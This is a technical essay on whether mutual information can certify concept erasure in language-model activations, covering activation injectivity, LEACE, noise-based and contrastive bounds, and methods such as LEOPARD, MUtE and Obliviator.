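For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. Random weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activation. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this remains true for all pairs together. The proof also shows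 that a gradient descent step cannot map a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not make the activations equal either.

Someone can still build a model that maps different prompts to the same activations. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input), swapping one for the other doesn't change the activations.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, which no actual model uses. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends it to every layer and to other smooth optimisers, such as Adam, but notes that the proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision training. The evidence for real models therefore comes mostly from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of their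 models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of one millionth. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

Rounding the activations can cause collisions. Von Strauss found none with 8 bits per number but a few with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in an experiment where they rounded the model's weights, but not its activations, to 4 bits.

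These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a concept label needs only a few collisions in the wrong places to lose a little information. Still, they make it reasonable to treat an unedited activation as a relabelled copy of the text. In that case

$$I(C;Z) = I(C;X).$$

If the text always determines the label, both sides equal H(C). The trivial upper bound is then exact, so no valid bound could be lower.

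This information may not be usable in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with SIPIT, an algorithm that guesses one token at a time and checks each guess by running the model. It reconstructed all 100 of their test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, and they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that distinct inputs are almost guaranteed to have distinct outputs on a finite dataset, so a useful definition of invertibility should require that computing the input from the output be feasible.

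Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on an activation, missing information is not the reason. This is right for information in the mathematical sense and for unedited activations. But erasure edits the activations, which could make the distinct activations of different texts identical.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

For a two-valued concept, the linear method LEACE makes the two class averages equal by removing one direction, that of the line joining them. Two texts have the same activation afterward only if their original activations differ by an exact multiple of that direction.

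A small example with four equally likely texts shows how little this can remove.

| Text | Label | Activation | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | + | (1, 3) | 3 |
| 3 | − | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | − | (−1, 2) | 2 |

The class averages are (1, 1.5) and (−1, 1.5), so LEACE removes the first coordinate. Both classes then average 1.5. A logistic regression probe, the usual linear probe, can do no better than predicting 50 per cent for every input, so its lower bound on the mutual information is zero. But the four remaining values are all different, so Z still determines the label and I(C;Z) is still 0.693 nats. A nonlinear probe can recover the label by learning that 1 and 2 belong to the − class.

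The same projection would have erased the concept perfectly if texts 3 and 4 had the activations (−1, 0) and (−1, 3), because each + text would then share its projected value with a − text. For a deterministic activation with finitely many possible values, perfect erasure requires every remaining value to come from texts of every class. A map that gives each text a different value cannot meet this requirement, even if probes can't predict the concept from its output.

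In a real model, the coincidence is unlikely. Ten thousand texts have about 50 million pairs, each with its own direction of difference, and a random direction in 768 dimensions would match none of them with probability 1. This is not a proof, because LEACE's direction depends on the same activations and so is not random. With only one text per class, for example, LEACE always merges the two. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it is about the unedited model. But there is no general reason for a linear projection to merge any two texts, so an erasure that defeats every linear probe may preserve all of the exact mutual information.

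Removing many more directions mostly shrinks the distances between texts. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied ten language models with between 124 million and 14.8 billion parameters. Projecting from d dimensions onto k of them reduced the typical distance between a prompt and its nearest neighbour to about √(k/d) of the original. Keeping 128 of 768 dimensions would leave about 41 per cent of the distance. Bell's theoretical explanation assumes that prompts differ about equally in all directions, but the measured differences were far from even, so he treats the rule as mainly empirical.

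Exact mutual information does not depend on these distances as long as they are not zero. Suppose texts 3 and 4 have the activations (−1, 0.001) and (−1, 2.999). After erasure, each + text is 0.001 away from a − text, and I(C;Z) is 0.693 nats. If that distance becomes zero, so does I(C;Z). Amjad and Geiger describe the same behaviour in training, where the information for discrete inputs stays constant as the weights change and jumps only when two inputs merge or separate.

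So knowing the missing density would not be enough, because I(C;Z) might equal H(C) even after an erasure that works well in practice. Some of the information that survives LEACE is usable, though. The nonlinear probes that Avitan and colleagues trained on its output relied on differences large enough for a small network to learn from.

### A case where the density is known: the sampled next token

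A language model's output does have a known conditional distribution. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the last activation, and a random number generator then uses these probabilities to pick the next token, T. For a given prompt x, the probabilities p(t|x) are the exact distribution of T. Amjad and Geiger recommend a similar step for classifiers. If we treat the network's outputs as the probabilities of a randomly drawn label, the mutual information between input and label is finite and changes smoothly with the weights.

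Suppose the prompts are unfinished biographies, half of them about women, and the next token is always "she" or "he". For half of the prompts in each group, the model gives the matching pronoun a probability of 0.99, and for the other half 0.61. Overall, the two pronouns are equally common. Using equal probabilities as q, the rate is

$$R = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.056 + 0.669) = 0.331 \text{ nats}.$$

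This is an upper bound on the information the token contains about the prompt, and therefore about gender. It is less than half the trivial bound of 0.693.

Here we can also estimate p(t|c), the token distribution given the concept. Averaging p(t|x) over many prompts about women gives p(t|c) for that group, since every prompt contributes a probability for each of the same two tokens. The matching pronoun has an average probability of 0.80 in each group, so I(C;T) is 0.193 nats. The same averaging does not work for a deterministic activation, because each prompt contributes a single point and hardly any two points coincide.

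The same problem occurs when the output is not random. If the model always outputs its most likely token, p(t|x) is a point mass and I(X;T) equals H(T). If a user sees the full list of probabilities instead of one sampled token, that list is a deterministic function of the prompt, just like an activation.

The bound on the token also reveals little about the activation it came from. The token is drawn at random after the network has computed Z, so T depends on the prompt only through Z, and I(C;T) cannot exceed I(C;Z). The 0.193 nats are therefore a lower bound on the information the activation contains about gender.

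## Which changes would supply the missing density?

A researcher can obtain a known density by adding randomness to the representation, by assuming a shape for its distribution, or by generating the inputs from a known model. Each option changes either the variable the bound applies to or what the researcher has to trust.

| Change | Density that becomes known | What the bound is about | What must be trusted |
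|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise or a stochastic encoder | p(z\|x) | The noisy representation only | The noise is random, and nobody sees the activation without it |
| An assumed family for each class, such as normal densities | p(z\|c) | The original activation | The assumed shape and the fitted parameters |
| Inputs from a known generator, and a map that can be inverted | p(x\|c), and through it p(z\|c) | Activations for that generator's inputs | The generator resembles real data, if the result is to carry over |

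### Adding noise to the activation

If a system adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an activation before releasing it, then Z = f(X) + σN, and p(z|x) is a normal density centred on f(x). The rate is then an upper bound on I(X;Z), and also on I(C;Z) because C affects Z only through X. A stochastic encoder works the same way, except that training sets the noise level.

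To see how much noise this takes, suppose the activation has d independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with standard deviation s. The marginal of Z is then normal with variance s² + σ², and using it as q makes the rate equal to the mutual information:

$$R = I(X;Z) = \frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a balanced two-valued concept, the bound is useful only below ln 2. With 4,096 coordinates, this requires

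$$2048\,\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right) < \ln 2, \qquad \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} < e^{(\ln 2)/2048}-1 \approx 0.000339, \qquad \frac{\sigma}{s} > 54.4.$$

The noise in each coordinate must be about 54 times as large as the signal.

| Noise divided by signal, σ/s | Upper bound on I(C;Z) (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,452 |
| 1 | 1,420 |
| 10 | 20.4 |
| 54.4 | 0.69 |
| 453 | 0.01 |

At a ratio of 54.4, the noisy activation contains only one bit of information about the whole input, so the noise has removed nearly all other information along with the concept. The bound is also very loose. If the concept moves a single coordinate by ±s, I(C;Z) is about 0.00017 nats at this noise level, about 4,000 times smaller than the bound.

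The calculation doesn't depend much on the assumptions. For activations that are not normal, the same formula gives the rate with the best normal q. Correlations between coordinates help only a little, because even if all the variance lay along one direction, the noise in each coordinate would have to be 37 times s.

The bound does not cover f(X) itself, which may contain far more information about the concept than its noisy version. It also assumes only one noisy release per text. Someone who obtains 100 releases of the same activation, each with fresh noise, can average most of the noise away, which raises the bound from 0.69 to 68 nats.

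### Subtracting the information that is not about the concept

The direct bound is loose because it counts everything Z reveals about the input. A tighter bound subtracts the part that has nothing to do with C. The information that Z contains about X and C together can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;Z) + I(C;Z|X) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C).$$

Once X is known, only the added noise is left in Z, and the noise is independent of C. The term I(C;Z|X) is therefore zero, which leaves an identity we used earlier, here solved for I(C;Z):

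$$I(C;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z|C).$$

An upper bound on the first term minus a lower bound on the second is an upper bound on I(C;Z). Both can be computed from p(z|x), without p(z|c). The rate bounds the first term. For the second, we can use the contrastive lower bound within each class. Let x₁ be the input that produced z, and draw x₂ to x_M independently from inputs with the same concept value. Then

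$$I(C;Z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|x_1)}{q(z)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|x_1)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(z|x_j)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(z|x_j)}{q(z)}\right].$$

The last expression replaces p(z|c) with a batch average, as a plug-in estimate would. A fitted density would pull the result down, but the batch average includes the input that produced z, so it overestimates p(z|c) on average and the result remains an upper bound. Like the leave-one-out bound, this one holds only in expectation, so a single run can fall below the true value.

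The ideal erasure of 10,000 texts from the previous section, where I(C;Z) is zero but the direct bound is at least 8.52 nats, shows how large M has to be. Suppose the encoder sends each + text and one − text to the same point, with the 5,000 points well separated, and then adds a little noise. With the true marginal as q, the difference bound gives:

| Samples per class, M | Upper bound on I(C;Z) (nats) |
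|---|---|
| 64 | 4.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 |

The contrastive term cannot exceed ln M, so the result is never less than R − ln M. Getting below ln 2 therefore requires M to be more than half of e^R. With 50,000 texts per class, the rate must be under 11.5 nats. For the 4,096 coordinates above, this requires noise at least 13 times the signal, which is better than 54 times but still destructive. Small codes are more promising. With eight coordinates and a signal twice as large as the noise, the rate is 6.4 nats and M must be at least about 310.

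Any looseness in the rate loosens the resulting bound by the same amount. If q adds 1 nat to the rate, the bound stays above ln 2 however large M is. The leave-one-out average over all classes can serve as q, but it also needs a large batch.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, used the same identity with a different lower bound on the second term. They trained a decoder r(x|z,c) to reconstruct the input from the code and the concept label:

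$$I(X;Z|C) \ge H(X|C) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln r(x|z,c)\right].$$

The decoder already has the label, so the code does not need to contain it. The entropy H(X|C) is unknown, but the encoder cannot change it, so training can ignore it. The penalty is therefore an upper bound up to an unknown constant, which means a researcher can minimise it but cannot report the bound's value in nats.

For the first term, they averaged the KL divergence between the encoder's densities for pairs of inputs, in batches of 128. On census data, a new probe predicted gender from their codes with 77.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.2 and 88.8 per cent for two earlier methods. Always guessing the more common gender would be 67.5 per cent accurate, so the codes still contained information about gender.

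In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) replaced the decoder with the within-class contrastive bound, which removes the unknown constant and the need to model the input. They point out that applying the rate directly to I(C;Z) would require p(z|c), so they split I(C;Z) into two terms. Their codes had eight coordinates. They used a trained scoring function instead of the encoder's density, which keeps the bound valid but can loosen it.

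They scored each method by the range of accuracy and fairness levels it could reach, with a maximum score of 1. On the census data, their method scored 0.307, compared with 0.182 for the method of Moyer and colleagues and 0.251 for one that combined a penalty on I(X;Z) with an adversary.

But by default they subtracted the contrastive term twice, because this worked better in training. The result is no longer an upper bound. In the example with 10,000 texts, subtracting the exact value of I(X;Z|C) twice would give −8.5 nats.

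Gupta and colleagues also prove that if I(C;Z) is small, any decision based on Z must select people from both groups at similar rates. A valid upper bound on I(C;Z) would therefore limit the difference between those rates. For two groups of equal size, their formula gives a maximum difference of about 28 percentage points at 0.01 nats.

### Assuming a shape for each class

A researcher who wants to keep the activation noise-free can assume that its distribution within each class belongs to a known family. If that distribution is normal with a known mean and covariance for each class, p(z|c) has an explicit formula and the finite sum gives I(C;Z) itself.

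In practice, the parameters have to be estimated, and fitted densities give a lower bound. Assuming a parametric family makes the size of the error predictable. If the family is correct and has k parameters per class, the average conditional error after fitting to n samples per class is about k/(2n) nats for large n. Adding this error to the plug-in estimate gives an approximate upper bound.

For 4,096 coordinates, a normal density with a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million parameters. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats would take about 420 million texts per class. Assuming independent coordinates cuts this to about 410,000, but this stronger assumption is less likely to be true, and the error formula does not hold if it is false. In the parity example, the same assumption gave an estimate of zero for a representation that determined the label.

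Two earlier kernel erasure methods depend on a similar assumption. They map activations to a large set of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly from those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that this would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed. Otherwise a classifier can still use nonlinear patterns among the features.

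### Synthetic data and invertible maps

With synthetic data, the researcher chooses p(x|c) and so knows it exactly. If the map f from input to representation is smooth and invertible, the density of Z follows from a change of variables:

$$p(z|c) = \frac{p(x|c)}{|\det J_f(x)|}, \qquad x = f^{-1}(z).$$

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. It is the same for every class, so it cancels in the ratio p(z|c)/p(z), leaving I(C;Z) = I(C;X). An invertible map therefore cannot remove any information about C. Researchers can use such maps to test estimators, because the maps can make the data look complicated without changing the true mutual information.

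Simai and colleagues demonstrate this with MiMiC, a method that steers a language model by applying an invertible map to its activations. After they steered the model away from toxicity, a new probe identified toxic prompts with 71.3 per cent accuracy, down from 86.8 per cent. When they undid the map before probing, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent.

Erasure needs a map that merges inputs from different classes. The density remains computable if each z comes from only a few known inputs, because we can add up their contributions. In the two-Gaussian test case, let X be the original variable, which is ±1 plus noise. Subtracting the class mean would give both classes the same distribution. An erasure function sees only X, so it has to guess the class from the sign:

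$$Z = X - \mathrm{sign}(X).$$

A given z can come from X = z + 1 if that is positive, or from X = z − 1 if that is negative. The two contributions add up to p(z|c), and the finite sum then gives I(C;Z) = 0.115 nats, about a third of the original 0.337. The best possible guess of the label is now right 64 per cent of the time, down from 84. The remaining information comes from the inputs that the function misclassified.

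This is essentially one step of the method in *MUtE*, which uses a separate invertible map to turn each class into a standard normal distribution. The method's guarantee assumes a perfect class predictor, and the paper derives a penalty for wrong predictions. Repeating the step can help. On two-dimensional synthetic data, 20 steps lowered a probe's accuracy from 81 per cent to chance.

The value of 0.115 nats is exact only for this generator. A language model that writes biographies for a given gender would be a more realistic generator. It assigns a probability to every text it writes, so I(C;X) would be computable for its texts, giving an upper bound on I(C;Z) for any representation Z of them. But this bound would be the same before and after erasure. A tighter bound would require finding all the texts that share each activation.

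### What recent erasure papers do instead

The erasure papers of 2025 and 2026 discussed here work around the missing density. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids optimising mutual information because it is hard to estimate from a finite sample. The paper relies on theoretical limits, which it calls outer bounds. If Z retains u nats about the input, for example, then

$$I(C;Z) \ge u - H(X|C).$$

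This follows from the difference identity, because I(X;Z|C) cannot exceed H(X|C). It limits what any erasure method can achieve, but gives no upper bound on what a particular representation reveals.

On synthetic data with finitely many possible inputs and known probabilities, the paper's method erased the concept completely. It also retained the maximum information when the classes had the same probabilities up to relabelling. On real embeddings, the method has to estimate the probabilities with kernel density estimation.

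Other papers try to make the distributions of Z for the different classes equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two classes, with k(z,z′) measuring the similarity of two representations,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z_+,z_+')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_-,z_-')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_+,z_-)].$$

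Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within classes to similarity between them, so samples are enough to estimate it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that, with a "characteristic" kernel, a population MMD of zero implies that the distributions are equal. LEOPARD trains only one parameter for each coordinate of each direction it keeps. Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that minimising MMD does not explicitly make the class averages equal, so they also propose applying linear erasure first.

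Mutual information can be large even when MMD is small. In the earlier example, where each + text is 0.001 away from a − text, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.0000005, while I(C;Z) is still 0.693 nats. This may be an advantage in practice, since a difference of 0.001 may be too small for a classifier to use, but it means MMD alone cannot give an upper bound on mutual information in nats.

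*MUtE* also matches distributions, using its invertible maps. It consistently reduced probes' accuracy to that of always guessing the most common class. On the biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0 to 70.2 per cent after erasure. With two earlier nonlinear methods, it fell to 55.4 and 51.2 per cent.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by adding up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of Z and functions of C. Akbari and colleagues use it in their method, Obliviator, because it captures nonlinear dependence and has a closed formula. For two equally common classes, coded as a pair of 0/1 indicators, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared MMD, so it has the same limitation as MMD.

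Simai and colleagues also penalise HSIC, but they preserve the other information by training a decoder to reconstruct the input from Z and C. They argue that this targets mutual information with the input more directly than Obliviator, which uses HSIC for preservation too. On BERT representations of biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent with gender accuracy at about 56 per cent, close to chance, while the two versions of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56 and 61 per cent.

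All these methods still rely on probes to check the result, so recent papers use stronger ones. Simai and colleagues use probes with five hidden layers because a weaker probe would make erasure look better than it is. They train each probe three times and report the highest accuracy.

Even a strong probe can miss information because of how the representation is scaled. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues tested two adversarial methods whose codes appeared to contain no information about gender, since a classifier trained directly on the codes could not predict it. After they rescaled each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves I(C;Z) unchanged, the same kind of classifier could predict gender.
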